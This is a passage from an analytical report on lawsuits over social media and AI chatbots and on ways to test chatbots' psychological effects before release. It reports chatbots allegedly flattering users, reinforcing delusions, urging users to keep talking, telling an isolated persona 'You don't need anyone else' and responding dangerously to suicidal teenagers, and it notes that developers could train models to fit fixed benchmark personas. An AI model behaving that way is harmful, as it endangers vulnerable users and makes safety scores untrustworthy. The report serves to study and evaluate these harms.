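States usually sue under consumer protection laws, which forbid unfair practices and deception. To prove deception, a state has to show that Meta misled people about the risks, but not that Instagram made any particular girl depressed. Deception is easier to prove from company documents than harm to an individual, and suing over it avoids much of the trouble with Section 230. In a ruling published by FindLaw, a federal judge allowed much of the case brought by other states to proceed because the alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" was the kind of conduct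 these laws cover.

That case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, with four states leading. It ended eight days later, when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion while denying the allegations. Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) reports that $12 billion of this is guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Suits by individuals and school districts continue.

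The settlement changes the product more than any earlier result did. Meta must restrict teenagers' access at night, limit their daily time on its apps and let them switch to a chronological feed. It must also hide like counts from teenagers by default, which Instagram had only made an option after Project Daisy.

The result somewhat supports the view that liability works. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called it proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". But the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, says that if Meta pays $17 billion over ten years, each year's payment will equal about ten days of its profit. That comparison may understate the deterrent, because a company deciding whether to keep a feature should compare the likely penalty with what that feature earns, not with the company's total profit. Nobody has published how much the disputed features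 earn.

An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff and raw data will check whether the company carries out the changes. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the public may never learn whether a limit on late-night use improves teenagers' sleep.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the national settlement is weaker than what his state had won in court. New Mexico's terms include a ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, so a lawsuit mostly about social media has already produced a rule for conversational AI.

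### Whether a chatbot is a product

The first major chatbot case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the app's characters had drawn him into an intense, sexualised relationship, and that the company had offered the app to children without adequate safeguards.

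In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy, so the ruling is not evidence that the bot contributed to Setzer's death.

The legal distinction between products and services mattered because a company that sells a defective product can be strictly liable, which means the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. For a service, the person usually has to prove negligence. One kind of defect is a design defect, a flaw in the design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

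US courts have been reluctant to treat words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the text of a mushroom guide as a product, although two readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants. Conway's ruling avoided this problem. It treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

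A missing age check is clearly part of an app's design rather than expression. Sycophancy is harder to classify because a flattering reply consists of words but is also the predictable result of a training method the developer chose. If courts treat sycophancy as expression, it would be one of the hardest mechanisms to sue over, even though it has the best evidence behind it.

Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It argued that its users have a right to receive what its characters say. Conway wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. A higher court could decide otherwise, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. Section 230 is a less obvious defence for chatbots than for social media because the company's own model writes the replies, but courts haven't settled how far it applies to chatbots.

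According to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law, the ruling also kept Google and Character.AI's founders in the case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without disclosing the terms. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided what had caused Setzer's death.

### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. The complaint alleges that the chatbot became his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations the way it stops requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

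*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is one of two ways to prove a design defect in California. The other is to show that a design's risks outweigh its benefits, usually by pointing to a safer design that was feasible. A plaintiff suing a companion app that begs users to stay could point to Flourish, which let people leave without pressure. A safer design for suicidal users is harder to agree on, because ending every conversation that mentions suicide might protect some people from dangerous replies but leave others alone at the worst moment.

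In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission and barred users from bypassing its safeguards.

Both accounts could be largely accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still say harmful things in the same long conversation. The 100 referrals help OpenAI because they show that it tried to direct him to support, but they also suggest that its system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. His earlier suicidal thoughts matter for specific causation but don't settle it, because a company can be liable for making an existing illness worse.

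In chatbot cases, a transcript records what the chatbot said and when. Social media cases mostly lack comparable evidence, because it is hard to reconstruct everything a girl saw on Instagram over six years. A transcript can show that a reply was reckless, but proving that a better reply would have saved someone's life is much harder and requires other evidence.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

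In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. One of the adults was Allan Brooks, the man with the supposed mathematical discovery.

In February 2026, a California judge coordinated these suits with others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), which lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions they share. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) covered 12 cases. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

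The plaintiffs' request for coordination included a list of alleged defects:

- a memory that stores intimate details about the user
- human-like mannerisms
- sycophancy
- prompts to keep the conversation going
- constant availability that could replace human relationships.

The list closely matches the ways chatbots differ from social media feeds. The experimental evidence is stronger for sycophancy and memory than for human-like mannerisms, and none of the experiments studied suicide or psychosis.

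OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and this is still a central dispute in the coordinated cases. If OpenAI wins on that point, it will avoid strict liability, but the plaintiffs can still claim negligence. The social media cases suggest that a negligence claim may be enough to win. Kuhl rejected the strict liability claims in Los Angeles in 2023, but KGM won on negligence.

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. Habib died six months after OpenAI introduced its tests for emotional reliance and mental health. If the allegations are true, a model that did well on those tests could still fail badly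 in a long conversation with a teenager.

In August 2025, according to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California state court. It alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and directed them at her, Fortune (2025) reports. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, and on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let that suit continue.

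OpenAI argued that the federal court should dismiss the family's suit because of a similar case in state court, and Seeborg disagreed. The ruling has no bearing on whether ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions, although The Answer San Diego's headline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, could suggest that OpenAI had lost an important argument about causation.

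State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is deception, as it was against Meta. The states say OpenAI claimed without good grounds, especially to parents, that ChatGPT was safe. They point to alleged cases in which ChatGPT assisted with violence or suicide, encouraged delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and displays of human emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent.

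If the states win, they will have shown that OpenAI's assurances went beyond its evidence. This would support premise 4, because a company that had properly studied its product's effects would have had better grounds for calling it safe. But a state could win without a court deciding how many users ChatGPT harmed.

### What OpenAI's counts of distressed users can show

The 33 cases in San Francisco would not show how common such harm is, even if every plaintiff won. For a larger number, people often cite estimates OpenAI published in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

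| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups may overlap. The figures also depend heavily on how well OpenAI's software detects these signs. Wrongly flagging one user in 1,000 would produce 800,000 false alarms a week, two-thirds of the number in the second row. The software would also miss people who hide what they are planning. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement could greatly alter the estimates.

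The table counts people who showed distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. In US government surveys, about 5 percent of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and more than 1 percent say they made a plan. Some of them will mention these thoughts to a chatbot they use every day.

The same problem arises with deaths. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, if a chatbot had 100 million users, about 9,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or about 170 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. At the American rate of about 14 per 100,000, the number would be about 14,000 a year. As chatbots spread, more grieving families will find that the person they lost had recently talked to one.

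The 9,000 is the number of deaths to expect if chatbots make no difference, and the real total could be higher or lower. Neither it nor OpenAI's 1.2 million is a count of deaths caused by chatbots. Suppose a chatbot caused 90 deaths a year among those 100 million people and prevented 180. The total would fall to 8,910, even though 90 families would have lost someone because of the chatbot. Nobody could detect either effect in the total, because chance alone typically moves a count of 9,000 by about 95 from one year to the next. The families in San Francisco could therefore be right even if the suicide rate is flat, but their cases can't show that chatbots have raised it.

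OpenAI's figures are better evidence of how much harm a chatbot's replies could do. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning and the chatbot responds dangerously to only 1 percent of them, 12,000 people a week receive a dangerous response. We can't tell from this whether any of them would die as a result, but developers should try to reduce that number without waiting to find out.

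### What clinicians' reports of delusion add

Counting chatbot conversations doesn't show whether a person's symptoms began before the chatbot use, but psychiatrists can examine the patient and ask relatives. In 2025 psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot's replies had encouraged the belief, but she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

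A report like this gives limited support for general causation. It shows a plausible sequence in which a person voices a strange idea, the chatbot endorses it and the person becomes more convinced. It can't show what would have happened to the person without the chatbot. People had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed, although a television couldn't respond to a viewer's suspicions and endorse them.

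Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions. That is fewer than one patient in 1,000, but it is probably an undercount because clinicians record chatbot use only if they ask about it or a patient mentions it. The study also had no comparison group of similar patients who didn't use chatbots.

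Specific causation is especially hard to prove when the person was already ill. In July 2026 a Californian with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Bipolar disorder can cause delusions by itself, so to win he would need evidence that the chatbot made an episode worse or longer, perhaps a transcript in which he doubted his delusions and ChatGPT argued him out of those doubts.

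Clinical reports are most useful for helping developers decide what to test. A developer can simulate a user who slowly becomes delusional and check whether the model starts to agree, without knowing how many real users have become ill that way.

### Whether liability can replace testing

Liability has advantages over a requirement to test. It doesn't delay useful products, and it lets the company, which knows its product best, choose the safeguards. It also covers dangers that no regulator thought of. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works less well when those who cause harm cannot pay for it or are unlikely to be sued.

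The incentive could be strong when a large company causes severe harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, and one in 100 of those people sues and wins $6 million, the amount the KGM jury awarded. With 1.2 billion users, the company would owe $7.2 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of testing. The incentive is weaker for the maker of a small companion app, which could shut down, as Soulmate did, and leave nobody with the money to pay damages.

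Liability does much less to address mild, gradual harm. If a companion bot made ten million people slightly lonelier, few would notice, fewer would blame the bot, and almost none could prove that it was responsible. A randomised trial could detect the change even though no participant could. Trials are worse at detecting rare, severe harm. If none of 3,000 participants becomes psychotic, the trial rules out only rates above roughly one in 1,000, so it could easily miss psychosis in one user in 10,000. Society would still need lawsuits and reports from doctors after a product had passed its trial.

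Lawsuits are also slow. Facebook admitted high-school students in September 2005, and the KGM jury reached its verdict more than 20 years later. The chatbot cases are moving faster, and the threat of a verdict can lead a company to change its product before the case is decided. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while it was still fighting the Garcia lawsuit and facing pressure from regulators. That was still more than a year and a half after Setzer's death.

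A trial can at least reveal information that companies had kept private. An observer quoted in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) says the Meta cases have given researchers and lawmakers access to thousands of documents. Settlements often stop this disclosure. The public did not learn the terms of the Garcia settlement or how a jury would have judged the evidence.

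The prospect of disclosure also gives companies a reason not to do research. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own studies. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an AI company not to study whether its users are getting lonelier, because it could have to hand over damaging findings.

Negligence law could remove the legal advantage a company gains by not studying its product. If a court held that a reasonable company would study a companion bot's effects before offering it to teenagers, a company that hadn't done so would be easier to sue. The plaintiffs in San Francisco make a similar argument when they allege that OpenAI sold ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. A verdict for them could in practice require other developers to do some testing, although a jury would decide whether a company had done enough only after it had been sued.

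## How psychological effects could be assessed before release

A court deciding whether a company tested its companion bot with reasonable care needs some idea of what careful testing involves. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* that there is no universal standard for judging a chatbot safe. But researchers have tried many of the methods that careful testing would need, and some arithmetic shows which harms each method could detect.

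A psychological impact assessment is a documented study of how a product is likely to affect its users' mental health. It is done before release and informs the release decision. This kind of assessment differs from several kinds of study that companies and researchers already do.

- A clinical trial of a treatment asks whether a product helps people with a particular illness. An assessment asks whether a product leaves its users worse off, even if nobody sells it as a treatment.
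- A privacy impact assessment examines what a company does with personal data. Snap's assessment of My AI was about data protection, and even a perfect one would not have asked whether teenagers slept less.
- A child-rights impact assessment covers all of a child's rights, including education, play and protection from exploitation. Mental health is only one part of it.
- In adversarial testing, testers try to make a model produce something forbidden, such as instructions for self-harm. This can miss harm from replies that are kind and within the rules.
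- Monitoring after release observes real users, some of whom may already have come to harm.

A full assessment would have four steps before general release, followed by monitoring to check its predictions.

| Step | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards and vulnerable groups | Foreseeable dangers | Dangers nobody thought of |
| Conversations with simulated users | Harmful replies, including replies to people in rare crises | Effects on real people |
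| Randomised trial with consenting users | Common effects, even mild ones | Rare events and slow harms |
| Staged release | Rarer events and faults in the finished product | Slow harms |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Rare, slow and unexpected harms | Whether the chatbot caused them |

Several proposals cover parts of such an assessment. Psychiatric Times' *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (2026) calls for stress-testing every new model before public release. In Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, William Agnew and three other specialists propose independent evaluators, access for outside auditors and benchmarks that draw on clinical expertise. The American Medical Association's *AI chatbots and mental health* recommends age-appropriate testing of technologies that affect children. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman argues in the American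 Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that evaluators should treat AI like any other health intervention and check for suicide, induced psychosis and worsening symptoms. Jacob Ward's proposed *Independent Validation of AI Mental-Health Safety Measures Act* cites social media companies' record of blocking independent audits.

These documents mostly say what should happen, not how to do it. The most developed methods are for simulated conversations.

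### Listing hazards and vulnerable groups

An assessment starts with a list of who might be harmed, how, and what the first signs would be. For a new voice mode in a general-purpose assistant, the list might include lonely adults who stop phoning friends, teenagers who talk to it until 3 a.m., and people with bipolar disorder whose grand plans the assistant praises.

Developers can build on existing work. The resources for a Data & Society discussion include a catalogue of risks for people with eating disorders, by Amy Winecoff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and a framework of four risk domains, by the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei. Wei pointed out in the discussion that a chatbot can do harm with a response meant to help, such as assuring someone that they will definitely be okay.

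For changes to an existing companion, Do and colleagues propose four yes-or-no questions. Does the change take away something the relationship depends on? Does it mainly affect vulnerable people? Has the company explained it poorly? Has the company failed to help users through the transition? They kept only questions a company could answer before making the change. Two of the researchers separately answered the questions for 30 past events and mostly agreed, but their agreement does not show how well the answers would predict distress about a future change.

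A list of possible harms determines what evaluators test for in the later steps. For example, OpenAI's required tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update did not include one for sycophancy.

### Replika's replies to invented users

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with simulated users. Replika was already on the market, but its maker could have used the same procedure before release.

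1. Language models drafted personas with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, a man and a woman for each, and one man from the incel community, an online subculture known for hostility to women. A clinical psychologist chose the best drafts. As a check, the model playing each persona filled in standard questionnaires and scored in the severe or clinical range.
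2. The personas used paid Replika accounts and first exchanged 40 getting-to-know-you messages with the bot, so that it would not treat them as new users.
3. Each persona then raised planned subjects, such as skipping meals or avoiding friends, in conversations of up to 15 turns. A second model scored every message for staying in character and asked for a rewrite if the score was too low.
4. GPT-5 labelled each of Replika's replies as harmful or not.

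This produced 1,674 pairs of a message and a reply, and 15.2 percent of the replies were harmful. Replika affirmed or echoed the user in 91 percent of its replies and almost never set a boundary. It gave no harmful replies when a depressed persona expressed active suicidal thoughts, but 47 percent of its replies were harmful when the persona was withdrawing from other people. One of these harmful replies was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Clark's tests with invented teenagers found a similar gap between responses to explicit dangers and responses to less obvious ones.

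The scenarios were designed to provoke bad replies, so the 15.2 percent figure does not estimate how often Replika harms its users. The percentages for individual scenarios are also rough, because most seem to come from about 32 replies each.

The labels are another weakness. The researchers, who were not clinicians, checked 250 of GPT-5's safety labels and agreed with 86.8 percent of them. If those 250 had the usual share of harmful replies, a program that called every reply harmless would have done almost as well, agreeing with the researchers about 85 percent of the time. The study would be stronger if it reported how many of the harmful replies GPT-5 caught.

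The study's main strength is that it tested the app people actually use, using accounts with a history. Under the same procedure, 35.7 percent of Character.AI's replies were labelled harmful. A developer could use the method to compare two versions of a bot, because many of the labelling errors would affect both versions alike.

### Scripts built from reported cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had allegedly contributed to serious harm, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done and what followed. It then wrote five new scenarios for each of 24 kinds of user, combining four age groups, two genders and three income levels, for a total of 2,160 scenarios.

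GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages in advance, in which the person's condition got worse in stages taken from clinical research. Four models replied to these messages, producing 157,054 exchanges. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm less likely, more likely or neither. It rated 53 percent of the replies as improving the situation and 37 percent as worsening it.

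On average, GPT-5 improved the situation in about 87 percent of its replies, compared with 26 percent for Euryale, a model popular for companionship and role-play. GPT-5 did worse at the earliest stage of a crisis (76 percent) than at the fourth (93 percent), although a good reply might prevent the most harm at the early stage. Users' age, gender and income explained only about 3 percent of the variation in results.

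Because the messages were fixed, the simulated person got worse whatever the chatbot said, so the study could not show whether a reply would have calmed a real user. GPT-5-mini was also given a description of the harm each scenario was expected to lead to, which may have made its judgments harsher. It may also have favored GPT-5, which is from the same model family and wrote the scenarios.

The 18 cases come from news reports and lawsuits, and many have not been tested in court. A developer can still usefully check for a dangerous pattern of replies without knowing whether it caused a particular death. But the 2,160 scenarios are variations on only those 18 cases, so they could miss dangers that none of the cases involved.

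### VERA-MH, Spiral-Bench and ImpactBench

A benchmark is a standard test that anyone can run on different models. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at the mental health company Spring Health for conversations that may involve suicide risk. A model plays 100 personas, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk. Each persona has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot being tested.

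Another model then judges each conversation by answering up to 35 narrow questions. It rates whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and was honest about the limits of AI. Testing one company's model costs about $220, so a developer could run VERA-MH before every update.

VERA-MH tests a model through its API, the connection programmers use, so it does not cover pop-up warnings and other features of the finished app. Every conversation starts without memory of earlier ones. The personas are public and do not change, so a developer could train a model to do well with them. The test is in English and reflects mainly American users.

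Spiral-Bench, created by the researcher Sam Paech, tests whether a chatbot encourages delusions. The model Kimi K2 plays a trusting user in 30 conversations of 20 turns, and GPT-5 grades each of the chatbot's replies for behaviors such as pushing back, flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion. In the first results, from summer 2025, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 points and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder.

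Scores like these depend heavily on the simulated user. *AI induced psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of personas. A third test, described in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), uses 16 scripted scenarios, and all eight models tested tended to go along with the user's delusions. A developer could choose the test on which its model scored best, so assessors should name their tests in advance and use more than one.

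Scores also depend on how the tester accesses the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) repeated 14 of the Spiral-Bench conversations in the real ChatGPT app by copying the messages in by hand. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. The results also changed over time. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT's GPT-5 model showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good. Two months later, the model offered under the same name showed more good behavior than bad by a similar factor, so a certificate issued in August would no longer have been accurate.

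The broadest of these tests is ImpactBench. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 measures of good and bad behavior, which the team used to test ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. Half the scenarios involve a teenager. In emotional conversations, the models often encouraged healthy coping, but they also invited the user to keep talking in all but 1.7 percent of tests. Some of those invitations may be polite and others may build dependence, but the score cannot distinguish between them.

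### Whether a model can judge like a clinician

People cannot read tens of thousands of conversations before every update, so these tests need a model to judge them. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that the first version of VERA-MH's judge matched clinicians' ratings only 41 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the subject. The judge never gave the worst rating, "Actively Damaging", which clinicians gave 7 percent of the time.

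The developers then replaced broad ratings with a chain of specific questions. To check the new judge, Bentley and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with the majority rating was 0.81.

So the judge's ratings match clinicians' ratings about as well as clinicians' ratings match each other, which is good enough for comparing models but less reassuring for deciding that a model is safe. Depending on which model served as judge, it identified 77 to 85 percent of the ratings of "high potential for harm". When clinicians disagreed with each other, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

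All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and trained on the same scoring guide. Their agreement shows that people can apply the guide consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might think it gives high scores to the wrong things. The external experts who checked ImpactBench agreed with one another much less, though their majority view matched the judge's in 83 percent of cases.

### Whether scores predict harm to people

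MIT Media Lab states that ImpactBench's scores do not directly measure effects on users, and the same is true of the other benchmarks. A model could get a perfect score and still leave people lonelier. A judge that agrees with clinicians can identify replies that experts would consider dangerous, but researchers have to follow the people who receive such replies to learn whether the replies harm them.

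Simulated users also differ from real ones. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study rated the realism of the personas' way of communicating 2.9 out of 5. When the clinicians rated how openly a persona disclosed its distress, only 37 percent of their ratings matched what the researchers had intended. This mismatch is serious because guarded people are the hardest to help. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user kept chatting while claiming to be riding in an ambulance and then to have reached the hospital.

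Research on other tasks raises similar concerns. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that agents (models that carry out tasks for a user) failed in different ways with simulated users than with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds that agreement among several simulators cannot replace checking with humans. More encouragingly, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work in which real participants and their simulated twins showed similar trends.

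Researchers could test whether benchmark scores predict psychological harm by randomly assigning people to versions of a chatbot with different scores and checking whether the versions with worse scores leave people worse off. Kirk and colleagues' trial used versions suitable for such a test, giving people the same model at five levels of warmth. People became more attached to the warm versions, but their emotional health was no worse after a month. A benchmark that gave the warm versions poor scores for encouraging dependence would have correctly predicted the attachment, but a prediction of worse emotional health would have been wrong.

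### How many people a trial needs

In a trial before release, volunteers would use either the new version or the current one for several weeks. Not telling them which version they had would largely remove the expectation effects that Meta blamed for Project Mercury's result. A third group with no chatbot would show whether using the product is better than going without, but its members would know which group they were in.

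The number of volunteers depends on the size of the effect. By convention, researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power), and accept a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect in either direction when there is none. These choices correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 on a bell curve. For a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

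Detecting a change in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations requires 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. Detecting a change half that size requires four times as many.

For an event that either happens or does not, such as a hospital stay for psychosis, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people it happens to in each group. If a chatbot doubles the risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the answer is about 235,000. Even groups that large would have only about 24 events in one and 47 in the other.

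| Effect to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Loneliness changes by 0.2 SD | 390 |
| Loneliness changes by 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| Loneliness changes by 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
| An event rises from 1 to 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| An event rises from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| An event rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

Trials can detect common, mild effects but not rare, severe ones. Developers need simulation before release and monitoring after release to detect the rare, severe effects.

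The MIT and OpenAI trial had 981 people in nine conditions, or about 109 in each. A comparison of two conditions had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least 0.38 SD. Combining the conditions that shared a mode, such as text, gives three groups of 327 and lowers that minimum to 0.22 SD. If loneliness scores at the start and end of the trial have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting score cuts the necessary sample by about half. The smallest detectable difference between two modes then falls to about 0.16 SD, which is still larger than the effect of a month off Facebook.

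The trial's nine conditions also allow 36 pairwise comparisons, about two of which would look significant by chance even if the conditions had no effect. The trial was also far too small to detect rare harms. If a chatbot caused psychosis in one user in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among 981 people would be about 9 percent.

A small trial should not count as a pass just because it found no significant difference, or companies could pass by recruiting hardly anyone. With 109 people per group, an estimated effect of zero would still be compatible with harm of about 0.27 standard deviations (SD). The company should state beforehand how much harm would be unacceptable, and release the product only if the trial rules out harm that large. With 1,570 people per group, an estimate of zero would rule out harm greater than about 0.07 SD.

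### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, a company offers a product to a small group first and widens access only if predefined measures stay within limits. A large company could easily include enough users to detect rare events. Two groups of 235,000 would together make up about 0.04 percent of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026. The same two groups would make up 87 percent of Replika's monthly users, who number roughly 542,000 by an estimate that Juneja and Lomidze cite. A small company would need to pool its data with others, or accept that it could detect rare harm only by monitoring users over a longer period.

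Stopping rules, the limits at which a company halts a trial, are useful only if the company sets them before it sees any results. Suppose a company gives a new AI companion to 235,000 consenting adults, about 24 of whom would normally need hospital treatment for psychosis during the trial period. The company could promise to halt the trial if the number needing such treatment reaches 35. Under this rule, the trial would halt about 97 percent of the time if the companion doubled the risk, and about 2 percent of the time if it had no effect.

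This example assumes that the company knows the normal rate and hears about every case. The second is probably harder, because a chat log does not show that someone went to hospital. The company would have to ask participants, and perhaps a relative they nominate, or get consent to check medical records.

For measures averaged across users, such as loneliness, the rule should also set how often the company checks the results. If there is no real difference, a team that tests for one five times during a trial, each time at the usual 5 percent level, still has about a 14 percent chance of finding one. An outside committee could check the results, as in many drug trials, so that the managers who want to launch the product do not also decide whether to stop the trial.

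The choice of measures matters as much as the limits set on them. OpenAI's small test of the April 2025 update measured users' approval and how much they used the model, and flattery can raise both. A rule that halted the release if users became less willing to apologise or spent less time with friends would have addressed more relevant effects.

Stopping a study can harm participants, who may grieve for the companion. The four questions from Do and colleagues apply here as much as to a commercial shutdown. The company should tell participants from the start that the companion may disappear, and plan how they can save their conversations or return to the old version.

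### Monitoring after release

Some harms will get through every earlier step. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, employs several of the researchers. A model searched the conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed those it found that Ash's own safety classifier had not flagged. The clinicians confirmed these signs in 80 conversations, and Ash had still given crisis resources in 77 of them.

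The clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six contained signs of risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, something that never happens in n cases probably has a true rate below 3/n, so the researchers put Ash's failures at no more than 0.5 percent of conversations. But only 1 percent of the conversations involved any risk, so Ash could fail almost half of the people who needed help and still be within this limit. The 77 out of 80 result is much better evidence that Ash does not fail that often.

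The audit found things a simulation would probably have missed. One user had made up a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm, and the classifier did not flag it when they used it later. The researchers also found that Ash and six general models scored close to 100 percent on two older safety benchmarks, so these benchmarks could no longer distinguish between the models.

An audit of transcripts shows what the chatbot said but not what the user did next, so companies also need reports from users, families and doctors. The AMA wants developers to be required to report serious incidents and keep tracking how their products affect users. Without a comparison group, such reports cannot show how many of the incidents the chatbot caused, but a cluster of similar reports can point to a hazard to include in the next assessment.

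### Slow harms and frequent updates

A companion bot might take a year to displace someone's friends, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times. The results of a year-long trial of one model would then apply to a model no longer in use.

A company could test a design choice instead of a model. For example, it could assign consenting users to have long-term memory switched on or off, and keep them in those groups through every update. After a year, the trial would show how memory affects people across a series of models, which is more useful to the next developer than results from a single version. The effect could still change if a later model used its memory very differently.

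A company could also keep a random group of volunteers on an older version for several months after everyone else has switched to the new one. This would give the update's slow effects more time to appear, but most users would already have received it.

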